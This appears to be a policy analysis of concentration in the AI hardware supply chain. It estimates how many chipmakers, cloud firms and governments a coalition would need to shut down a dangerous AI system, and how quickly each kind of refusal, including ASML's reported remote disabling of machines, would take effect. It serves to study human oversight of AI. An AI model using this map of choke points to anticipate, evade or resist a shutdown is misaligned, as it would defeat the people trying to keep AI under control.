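The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), written for competition authorities, reports that one firm holds over 80% of the market in each of advanced lithography (ASML), advanced AI chip fabrication (TSMC) and GPUs for AI (Nvidia). The three largest firms in each of high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and chip-design software hold over 60% of that market. These figures are rough because the OECD took them from earlier studies and did not define each market as a regulator would in a legal case.

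The OECD does not consider concentration bad in itself. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024, and large profits can reward such spending. The danger is that a dominant firm may turn from innovating to protecting its position. It might offer discounts to customers who avoid its rivals, or buy promising start-ups before they can compete.

New rivals are slow to appear. Chipmaking tools alone can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a newcomer has to sell a great deal to cover the expense. A data centre can take years to build and connect, and a chip factory takes longer, so demand may have changed by the time it opens. Switching suppliers is also expensive for customers, who may have signed multi-year contracts or written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software. Different chips may also need different cooling and power systems.

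The OECD also worries about vertical integration, in which one firm operates at several layers. Google, for example, has its own accelerators, data centres and undersea cables, rents out computing power, and builds AI models that it puts into its search engine and Android phones. Integration can improve coordination and lower prices, and a large firm from a neighbouring layer may be the only one rich enough to challenge a dominant supplier. But a firm that competes with its own customers has a reason to refuse to supply them, because it can give up sales now to gain a stronger position later. That concern helped stop Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also use. The companies abandoned the deal in 2022 after authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union objected.

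Small groups of suppliers can also collude. From 1998 to 2002 the makers of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, coordinated their prices. According to the OECD, the cartel included Samsung, Hynix and Micron, the three companies that now make high-bandwidth memory. Samsung paid a $300 million fine in the United States, and Micron avoided a European fine by informing on the others. The cartel is some evidence for the optimists' claim that a few chip firms can act together, although these firms colluded to make money and would lose it in a shutdown.

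*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that several feared barriers to entry for AI developers have mattered less than expected, and that many different models are available. This does little to weaken the case for a small coalition, since dozens of competing developers can all rent computing power from the same three clouds.

### A British remedy

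By late 2025 no competition authority had completed an enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure. In July 2025 the *Cloud services market investigation* by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended with a recommendation to consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA chose a milder remedy, accepting commitments from both firms on interoperability and on egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* points out that the commitments are not binding.

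By October the two firms had dropped data transfer fees for customers who switch provider and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA wants them to do more and may still open a formal investigation.

Making it easier to switch between clouds would have mixed effects on a shutdown. If one cloud firm refused to host a system, its developer could move more easily to another, so a partial coalition would achieve less. A coalition of all the large clouds would be no harder to assemble, because easier switching would not add any data-centre owners. It could even make a shutdown less disruptive if hospitals and tax offices could move their work elsewhere before a cloud closed. Remedies that brought in new chipmakers or large data-centre owners would do more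 to enlarge the coalition that a shutdown would need.

### Why governments want their own supply

Suppliers with the power to cut off an AI can also use that power against a country. If a chipmaker stops deliveries, a foundry stops production or a cloud firm suspends an account, the effect on the customer is the same whether the reason is a dangerous AI, a trade dispute or a war. The customer therefore has to trust both the supplier and the government that can give it orders.

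When Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment, in 2020, China's competition authority approved the deal on conditions that included continued supply to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. But those conditions did not bind the US government, which began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from delivering chipmaking machines to China. In December 2025 the US allowed Nvidia to sell one restricted chip, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers, and in April 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced new export control bills. A Chinese company planning a data centre therefore has to guess what American policy will be when it needs replacement chips.

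Countries friendly to the United States have similar worries. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under its rules for the largest technology firms. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that cloud markets must "secure Europe's tech sovereignty" (Pala, 2026, *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules*). She was speaking about competition and did not mention a cut-off. The CMA connects the two subjects more directly, as it wants government and critical organisations to be able to switch and combine providers because avoiding dependence on one matters for "resilience and strategic autonomy".

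The fear of a cut-off became more concrete that same month, when the US order on foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. Customers in allied countries lost access, and their governments had no formal part in the decision.

Governments are spending heavily on supply of their own. The OECD lists a European plan to raise €200 billion for AI, of which €20 billion would go to very large computing centres called gigafactories. South Korea has announced over $23 billion for its chip industry, and Japan plans at least $65 billion by 2030. This spending will not all buy the same kind of independence. A gigafactory filled with Nvidia chips would protect European users if Amazon or Microsoft refused to serve them, but its owner would still need Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers for replacements. Probably no single country can soon afford a second source at every layer of the supply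 chain that has few suppliers.

### Accidents and private vetoes

A choke point in a supply chain is what engineers call a single point of failure, a part whose failure stops the whole system. An earthquake, a fire or a blockade can stop deliveries as surely as a deliberate refusal. The OECD warns of shortages in advanced chips and lithography machines, which a few companies make in a few places. A much smaller disruption, a delay in Nvidia's deliveries in 2024, was a key reason one cloud provider lowered its estimate of AI revenue for 2025.

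A rough calculation shows why people concerned with resilience want several suppliers at every layer. Suppose production passes through three layers, each with one supplier, and each supplier has a 2% chance a year of a long stoppage. The chance that at least one layer stops is about 6% a year. Adding a second, independent supplier that could take over completely at one layer lowers that chance only to about 4%. Adding such a supplier at all three layers lowers it to about 0.1%.

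Protection against accidents does not always require more firms. If TSMC made its most advanced chips in several distant countries, an earthquake in Taiwan would do less damage, and a coalition would still have to persuade only one company. However, the coalition might need more governments to agree, since each could order the factory on its territory to keep working. A small coalition is therefore easier to reconcile with resilience than with independence, because a country that wants independence needs a supplier that no foreign government can stop.

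People who worry about private power also object that a few firms able to stop AI in an emergency could block it at any other time. Their directors are unelected and answer to shareholders, and nothing in the hardware limits them to cutting off dangerous systems. The OECD notes that control over who gets supplied becomes "a strategic lever" during shortages, when dominant cloud and chip firms may favour their own projects or preferred partners. Some of those partners are AI developers in which the firms own shares. Such a firm might cut off a competitor's model on a weaker suspicion of danger than it would need to stop its own.

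Breaking up supply would be one answer to this objection, but so would taking the decision away from the firms. A law could require a dominant supplier to serve all customers on equal terms unless a public authority ordered it to stop. China's conditions on Nvidia resemble the first half of this rule, and Britain's proposed new clause 12 would have added something like the second half for data centres. The coalition could then stay small without its members being free to choose their targets. Critics of corporate power would be more satisfied with this than foreign governments, which would still depend on the decisions of another country's public authority.

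### How using the lever weakens it

Each cut-off, or threat of one, gives buyers a reason to build substitutes. Building a substitute makes sense when its extra cost is less than the expected loss from a cut-off, which is the probability of a cut-off multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose the damage would be $100 billion and the substitute would cost an extra $20 billion. A buyer that puts the probability at 5% expects to lose $5 billion and keeps importing. If it raises its estimate to 30% after seeing a cut-off elsewhere, the expected loss becomes $30 billion and the substitute is worth building.

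A ban can also reduce C. Domestic chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products, and these sales fund improvements to their chips. The foreign supplier loses revenue that could have funded its research.

The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* calls the result "designing out", the deliberate removal of restricted technology from a product. It cites Huawei, which replaced Qualcomm's chips with its own in a smartphone, and Qualcomm lost 60 million chipset sales in 2024 as a result. The case shows how a buyer responds, but smartphone chips are not accelerators, so it doesn't show how soon a buyer could replace Nvidia. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but calls cutting American firms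 off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

Defenders of export controls reply that China would have built its own industry anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, points out that Beijing has funded its chip drive since 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. FDD (2025) argues that well-targeted controls raise China's costs, delay its progress and give the United States time to expand supply among its allies. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) adds that selling chips to China will not win lasting loyalty to American technology. If so, holding back on export controls would not preserve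 the ability to use chip supply to help enforce a shutdown either.

The 2014 date is good evidence that controls did not start China's effort, but it does not show whether they accelerated it. Controls could hurt Chinese AI developers for some years while also pushing more customers towards Chinese chipmakers. The entry barriers that concern competition authorities slow this shift, so the leverage from concentrated supply should weaken over years rather than weeks.

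An emergency shutdown might also provoke less substitution than a trade restriction. If a coalition cut off one dangerous system everywhere, including in its own members' countries, other buyers would have less reason to think they were next. But they would need to believe that the power was only for emergencies, which becomes harder each time a government uses the same choke points for commercial or military advantage. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that export controls historically served national security, were seldom imposed by one country alone, and were never used as bargaining chips. On this view, governments that want to be able to use these choke points in an emergency should avoid using them in other disputes.

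### Dispersal among willing and unwilling states

Adding suppliers need not weaken a coalition much if the new ones are in countries that would join it. Suppose a layer has two firms that decide independently, each with a 90% chance of refusing supply when asked. The chance that both refuse is 81%. Adding a third firm that is equally willing lowers the chance that all refuse to 73%. If the third firm is instead in a hostile state and has only a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse falls to 8%.

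One possible compromise is for allied countries to build their own factories and data centres and agree in advance on when to shut them down. Customers would have more choice, accidents would do less damage, and each firm would have less power. The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is a partial precedent. Its members draw up lists of technologies with both civilian and military uses by consensus, which makes it harder for a buyer to get round one country's controls by going to another.

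The compromise is weak because willingness can change. Europe wants its own supply partly so that it can refuse Washington's demands, and it might then refuse a shutdown too. A consensus rule makes this worse in an emergency, since one member can block a decision. Governments have the most influence over a new supplier while they are paying for its factory, so they could make the subsidy conditional on a duty to stop supplying when the coalition decides on a shutdown. They have no such influence over China's new chipmakers, and China has the strongest reasons to build a supply chain that nobody else can stop.

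## How many firms control each layer

One firm makes EUV lithography machines, while at least several dozen own AI chips. The number of firms grows along the supply chain from manufacturing to data centres. A coalition would therefore need fewer members to stop production of new chips than to switch off the chips already running.

### Machines, wafers, memory and packaging

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives that layer a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 10,000.

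TSMC earned 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*, which the market research firm updates every quarter. Squaring each foundry's share gives the HHI:

| Foundry | Home | Share of revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 75% | 5,625 |
| Samsung | South Korea | 6.4% | 41 |
| SMIC | China | 5% | 25 |
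| UMC | Taiwan | 4% | 16 |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 3% | 9 |
| All others | Various | 7% | About 20 at most |

The squared market shares add up to about 5,700, which makes the market as concentrated as one with 1.75 firms of equal size. In the second quarter of 2024, TSMC had 65% of the market, and the same calculation gives about 4,400. Counterpoint attributes much of TSMC's recent growth to demand for its most advanced processes and its packaging.

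These shares cover all the chips that foundries make for other firms, including phone and PC chips and older, simpler types. They measure revenue, so TSMC's share rises if it raises prices faster than its rivals, even if it makes no more chips. Figures for advanced AI chips alone are less exact. The OECD puts TSMC's share at over 80%, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, says the company has the "vast majority" of capacity at three and five nanometres.

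If TSMC refused to make AI chips, the supply of AI chips could in principle fall by much less than TSMC's share of advanced production. In 2024 and 2025, the four leading US chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity for AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Other buyers included makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment. A rival foundry with a tenth of the world's leading-edge capacity could therefore have replaced most of the AI wafers by turning away all its other customers.

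Designers would first have to adapt their chips to the rival's process. Samsung, the obvious candidate, still needs to raise the proportion of working chips from its newest process before it can win many advanced orders. Epoch expects AI to take a larger share of advanced capacity as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to three nanometres, which would leave less room for a substitute.

Three firms make all high-bandwidth memory, so even without their individual shares, the largest must hold at least a third of the market and the largest two at least two thirds. The HHI cannot be below 3,333. If one maker refused to supply, the damage would be greater than one would expect from its market share, because the other two would have little spare output. Epoch describes all three as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027.

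Epoch says TSMC essentially controls the capacity for CoWoS, its own packaging technology. How much that matters depends on whether designers could use something else, and Epoch says conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the logic and memory dies of a modern AI chip. The four US designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and still took 80% to 85% after TSMC expanded it. Even if Samsung made the logic dies, designers would probably still need TSMC to package them.

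### Who owns the installed chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers.

The breakdown below combines several of Epoch's estimates, in H100-equivalents. It uses an assumed world total of about 20 million, and the figures for grouped owners are what remains after subtracting the others.

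| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 35% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All others | 3.3 million | 17% |

Owners rarely say how many chips they have, so Epoch starts with estimated sales and divides them among buyers. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers provide around half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that revenue among companies using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Epoch estimates that for most of 2025, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7%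 to 8%.

Hyperscalers pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of chips is a little higher than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at 50% and d at 10%, this ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6% to account for the discount.

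Epoch uses other methods where it has better evidence. CoreWeave publishes its electricity capacity, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch works out how many chips that could power. Epoch counts xAI's chips from studies of the company's data centres in Memphis. It assigns all Google's TPUs to Google, all Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all Huawei's accelerators to Chinese customers.

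The results are rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips again among the "other" owners and inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The figures still cover only five designers' chips. Epoch also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which it considers a minor omission because most of the stock is so new.

Chips that have been sold are not necessarily running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. A coalition planning an immediate shutdown would care about the chips in operation, though the others could be running by the time it acted.

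The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Counting the median estimate would raise the Chinese share from about 5% to between 8% and 9%. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch attributes those to the cloud firm that owns them. This is reasonable for a study of shutdowns, since the cloud firm can cut off a customer's access.

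Epoch's latest ownership figures are for the end of 2025 and may already cover less than half of the world's AI chips. The stock tripled that year to 20 million H100-equivalents, which means about 13 million were added. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing capacity added each year grows about 2.5 times annually. At that rate, about 33 million would be added in 2026, and the 2025 stock would be less than 40% of the total by the end of the year.

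The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. Nvidia reported that its other data-centre customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch lowered its estimate of the five firms' share of Nvidia's sales to 53% for that quarter. Google has also begun selling TPU systems to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so it no longer owns all TPUs. However, Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

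### Who designs them

Nvidia's share of accelerators depends on which chips count as accelerators. The OECD's figure of over 80% is for GPUs, so it excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers both, along with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

Epoch's ownership estimates imply that Nvidia chips made up about two thirds of installed AI computing power at the end of 2025. Owners other than the five hyperscalers had 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents installed, or 29%. Roughly 600,000 of these were Chinese-owned chips from designers other than Nvidia, mainly Huawei, and nearly all the remaining 5.2 million were Nvidia's. Epoch thinks the hyperscalers own around 60% of all Nvidia computing power. The 5.2 million would then be the other 40%, which puts Nvidia's total at about 13 million H100-equivalents, or 65% of installed computing power.

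Google's TPUs supplied almost 4 million more, or about 20%. Nvidia and Google could therefore have stopped the design and sale of the chips that provide about 85% of installed computing power. Amazon and AMD account for most of the rest. The HHI for this layer is about 4,700, a little lower than for foundries.

Google's share of new chips may now be larger. Broadcom, its supply partner for TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the previous quarter's amount and half of all the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025. A coalition that wanted Google to stop supplying TPUs might also achieve this by persuading Broadcom to stop shipping them.

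### What cloud revenue measures

Figures for cloud revenue are easier to find than figures for chip ownership, but they are a poor substitute. Amazon had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy reported by TelecomTV. Together the three had 61% of $167.7 billion in quarterly revenue. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre, AWS perd du terrain* (2026) puts Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. These shares give an HHI of roughly 1,350 to 1,400, equivalent to about seven equal-sized firms.

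The three leaders' latest combined share, 61%, is down from 63% a year earlier and reverses two years of small gains. Their third-quarter share was 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives a combined 67%, but the individual shares it lists add up to only 63%, so a sudden drop from 67% to 61% probably did not happen.

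Synergy counts what customers pay for rented computing and related services, and only about a third of that is for AI. The rest is for ordinary work such as running companies' databases and websites. Meta has no cloud division, so it does not appear among the leaders even though it owns about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Google's revenue share likewise does not reflect the chips it uses for its own search engine and advertising.

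Anthropic's appearance in the top ten is a further problem because it owns very little of the hardware it uses. Its 2% presumably comes from selling access to models that run on other companies' chips. If Anthropic stopped selling that access, the companies that own the chips could rent them to somebody else.

### Owners and users

The firm that owns a chip often does not decide what runs on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used across research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column shows Epoch's median estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating.

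| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of operating total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million, or 38%. They could together withdraw many of the best-known models, but most AI chips would still be available for other work. Much of the remaining capacity runs systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram users, and some runs models that anyone can download.

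OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI computing power. In a hypothetical case from Epoch, they start with 20% of the total, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch does not present this as a forecast, but it shows how the use of AI chips could become more concentrated than their ownership.

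Completely cutting off a developer's computing power against its will would require every company that supplies it to refuse. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has also signed contracts with Google and Amazon, so at least five companies would have to refuse. Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. In 2026 it added CoreWeave and agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Cutting Anthropic off would therefore take at least four companies.

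A willing developer could do most of the shutdown itself, but perhaps not all of it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and Epoch says OpenAI has no operational control over the computing power used for this. That computing power could add about 25% to OpenAI's total. Both companies would therefore have to act to stop OpenAI's models, even if OpenAI wanted them stopped.

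### The smallest coalition at each layer

The table below gives the fewest firms whose combined shares reach 50%, 70% and 90% of each layer. A range means the published figures allow more than one answer, and a blank means they are not sufficient to determine one. The last column lists the home governments of the firms counted toward the 70% threshold.

| Layer and measure | 50% | 70% | 90% | Home governments at 70% |
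|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | 1 | 1 | Netherlands |
| Foundries, revenue from all chips | 1 | 1 | 4 or 5 | Taiwan |
| Foundries, advanced AI chips | 1 | 1 | | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | South Korea, perhaps with the United States |
| CoWoS packaging capacity | 1 | 1 | 1 | Taiwan |
| Accelerator design, installed computing power | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | United States |
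| Ownership of AI chips | 3 or 4 | 5 | At least 10 | United States |
| Cloud revenue | 3 | 6 | | United States and China |
| Use by AI developers | Probably more than 5 | | | |

The five hyperscalers' estimated ownership share is 71%, barely enough for the 70% coalition. If that estimate is slightly too high, the coalition would also need CoreWeave.

Going from 70% to 90% would be much harder. CoreWeave and xAI would bring the total to about 78%, but the remaining owners are small. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so adding all 15 would contribute less than 4 or 5 points. Even with every Chinese company as well, the coalition would fall slightly short of 90%. The rest belongs to smaller cloud firms, businesses, research laboratories and government-backed projects. The "at least 10" in the table is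 therefore a mathematical minimum, and the real number is probably several times larger.

A coalition would need at most 11 companies to control at least 70% of every layer from EUV machines to chip ownership: ASML, TSMC, the three memory makers, Nvidia and the five hyperscalers. Stopping the production of new chips would take fewer, but a broader coalition would depend less on any one company's cooperation.

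### How many governments have authority

Four governments have authority over those 11 companies because they host the headquarters. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, and the United States has the other seven. China would be the fifth if the coalition also wanted to stop SMIC and Huawei. The American government has the widest choice. It could reach 70% of chip ownership through five domestic firms. It could also reach 70% of cloud revenue without Alibaba by adding CoreWeave and Anthropic to the American companies already in the table's coalition.

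The US government can also influence companies based elsewhere. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024. New US export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to the memory makers, including the two South Korean ones. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled memory before the controls took effect. Buyers outside the four big US designers took about 38% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024, which Epoch thinks is consistent with those reports.

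Export controls restrict sales to foreigners, but a shutdown would also require orders about what companies do at home. A government with authority over a firm may lack a law that permits such orders. Sobel's amendment in Britain was an attempt to create such a law for data centres.

Governments also have authority over data centres in their territory, whoever owns them. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch's study of customs records and Chinese production. This 72% is close to the hyperscalers' 71%, but it measures the chips' location rather than their ownership. American companies have data centres abroad, and foreign companies have some in the United States.

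The remaining 18% or so is spread over other countries, some of which want computing power they control themselves. Nvidia says such "sovereign AI" projects provided 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies own most of these projects, but the host government could order a shutdown or forbid one. The United States and China together could order the shutdown of about 82% of the world's AI computing power, the share located on their territory. Without China, the United States would need the cooperation of almost every other country to cover 90%.

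## How soon each kind of refusal would take effect

ASML and TSMC could each stop most production of new AI chips, but the chips already installed would keep running for years. Data-centre owners could switch off most of the installed chips within days if they agreed to. The refusals that need the fewest companies would therefore take the longest to affect AI that is already running.

### Lithography machines without their maker

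A refusal by ASML to sell new machines would take effect most slowly, because chip output would stop growing but would not fall. Suppose the world had 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 (the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 plus about 33 million more at recent growth rates). If output then stayed at 33 million a year and a fifth of the stock wore out each year, the stock would grow to about 73 million by the end of 2027 and eventually level off near 165 million, where losses equal new output (33 ÷ 0.2).

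The restraint would be even weaker than that at first, because AI chips used only about a ninth of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, and AI companies have increased production by outbidding phone makers for the rest. However, CNAS finds that they are starting to run out of capacity to take over.

Refusing to service installed machines would act sooner. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Most of the evidence on how long machines last without this help comes from the debate over China, which has ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines but not its EUV ones. The estimates vary:

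- Paul Triolo, an American expert on Chinese technology, described a decline over "weeks or months" in a Reuters explainer published by BusinessLIVE (2024).
- CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) cites an expert who says the machines need ASML's maintenance about every six months. It expects a cut-off to degrade China's DUV machines significantly within a year, whereas with regular service they might last 30 years.
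- Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the affected tools would all be inoperable within a year.

These are predictions, since nobody had tried to run an advanced ASML machine without the company's help as of April 2024, according to Reuters. The decline may be slower than predicted. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could go to work for the factories, and owners could strip some machines to repair others. Chinese factories already buy wafer stages, optical parts and sensors from third parties, according to *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* in Tom's Hardware.

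Russia may be a harder test of how soon refusing spare parts would take effect. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, a set of Dutch parliamentary questions, Van der Burg and Kamminga (2024) asked about a press report that Russia was making chips on old ASML machines, and whether at least 170 spare parts had reached Russia since the start of the war in Ukraine. The questions do not establish that the parts arrived, and old machines are simpler to keep running than new ones.

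Specialised parts are likely to run out first. Reuters found no known alternatives to ASML's lenses and lasers, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to replace the light sources, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk says losing the lithography machines could still end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

EUV machines would probably fail sooner, since they need more upkeep. TSMC does some of the routine work itself, and CNAS reports that the company has delayed maintenance to raise its three-nanometre production above planned capacity. A factory can evidently put off some servicing, but machines that were already overdue would be worse off when parts stopped arriving. Output would probably fall sharply within a year, though nobody has tested this.

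The decision to stop servicing can also take months. As drafted in March, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have required American officials to press allied governments to deny licences for servicing equipment at certain Chinese factories. Allies would have had 150 days to comply before the United States imposed the controls itself, according to ChinaTalk. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers later softened the ban to a requirement that companies get American permission before servicing restricted tools.

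### Could ASML switch the machines off remotely?

A remote shut-off would avoid the wait for machines to break down. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The Bangkok Post's copy of the report, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, cites two anonymous sources who said ASML had reassured the Dutch government about this ability. They described a forced shut-off that ASML can carry out as part of its regular servicing and updates, and said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

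The claim that ASML and TSMC can remotely disable chip-making machines is plausible but unconfirmed. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment, as the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* also reports. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", but he might have meant that it would lose its foreign suppliers. Bloomberg's report doesn't explain whether the shut-off would work on a machine disconnected from outside networks.

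TSMC would presumably want its machines disabled if an invader took them, but in an AI shutdown it might resist and could have time to disconnect them. Disabling the machines would also stop them from printing chips for phones and PCs.

### From wafer to working server

TSMC could stop the supply of new chips faster than ASML could by withholding servicing. As a rule of thumb, an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, and packaging and testing add several weeks. If the whole process takes four months and output is 33 million H100-equivalents a year, about 11 million are in production at any time. If TSMC started no new wafers but finished these, deliveries would continue for months. If it instead held back everything on its premises, including chips awaiting packaging, deliveries would end once companies further down the chain had used up their stock.

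Customers would struggle to find another supplier. CNAS estimates that a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Buyers have reserved TSMC's two-nanometre capacity through 2028 and all the output of a planned fourth factory in Arizona, which was not yet under construction by May 2026.

A refusal by Nvidia or another chip designer would reach data centres even sooner, but some chips would already be on their way. Epoch AI notes that the neocloud CoreWeave took about three months to install hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The full delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, before any cloud firm does. Epoch's estimates imply that between 4 and 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If all sales had stopped then,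 the computing power in use could still have risen by between 25% and 67% as owners installed the chips they had bought.

A chip designer that refuses one customer may supply another instead. When regulatory uncertainty held up Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China in March 2026, the company moved its TSMC capacity for those chips to Vera Rubin chips for American buyers. China got fewer chips, but this did not reduce the world's supply.

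### How fast the installed chips would wear out

Once deliveries stop, the stock shrinks only as chips fail or owners retire them. If this happens at a constant rate d a year, a stock of S falls after t years to

S × e^(−dt)

With an illustrative annual rate of 20%, d is 0.2 and the share of chips still running after one year is e^(−0.2), or 82%. The loss is 18% rather than 20% because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking stock. Half the chips would still be running after about three and a half years.

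The correct rate, d, is uncertain. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figures are controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. In this model, a chip's average life is 1/d, so a rate of 20% means five years. The five to seven years suggested in *a tai which kills all humans might also doom itself* would put d between 14% and 20%.

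A constant failure rate also implies that old and new chips are equally likely to fail. If chips wear out with age, a stock of mostly new chips would lose few at first and many more later. The last column of the table shows an extreme case in which every chip lasts exactly five years and the stock had been tripling every year before the halt.

| Years after the halt | d = 14% (seven-year average life) | d = 20% (five years) | d = 33% (three years) | Every chip lasts exactly five years |
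|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 82% | 72% | 99% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 51% | 96% |
| 3 | 65% | 55% | 37% | 89% |
| 4 | 56% | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| 5 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 0% |

Chips might be lost more slowly than recent experience suggests, because owners usually replace working chips when better ones become available, and a halt in production would remove that reason. Meta has said it will extend the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. CNAS also cites analyses which found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, which gives owners good reason to keep old chips running. But a long halt would also cut off spare parts for the servers around the chips, which would raise the failure rate.

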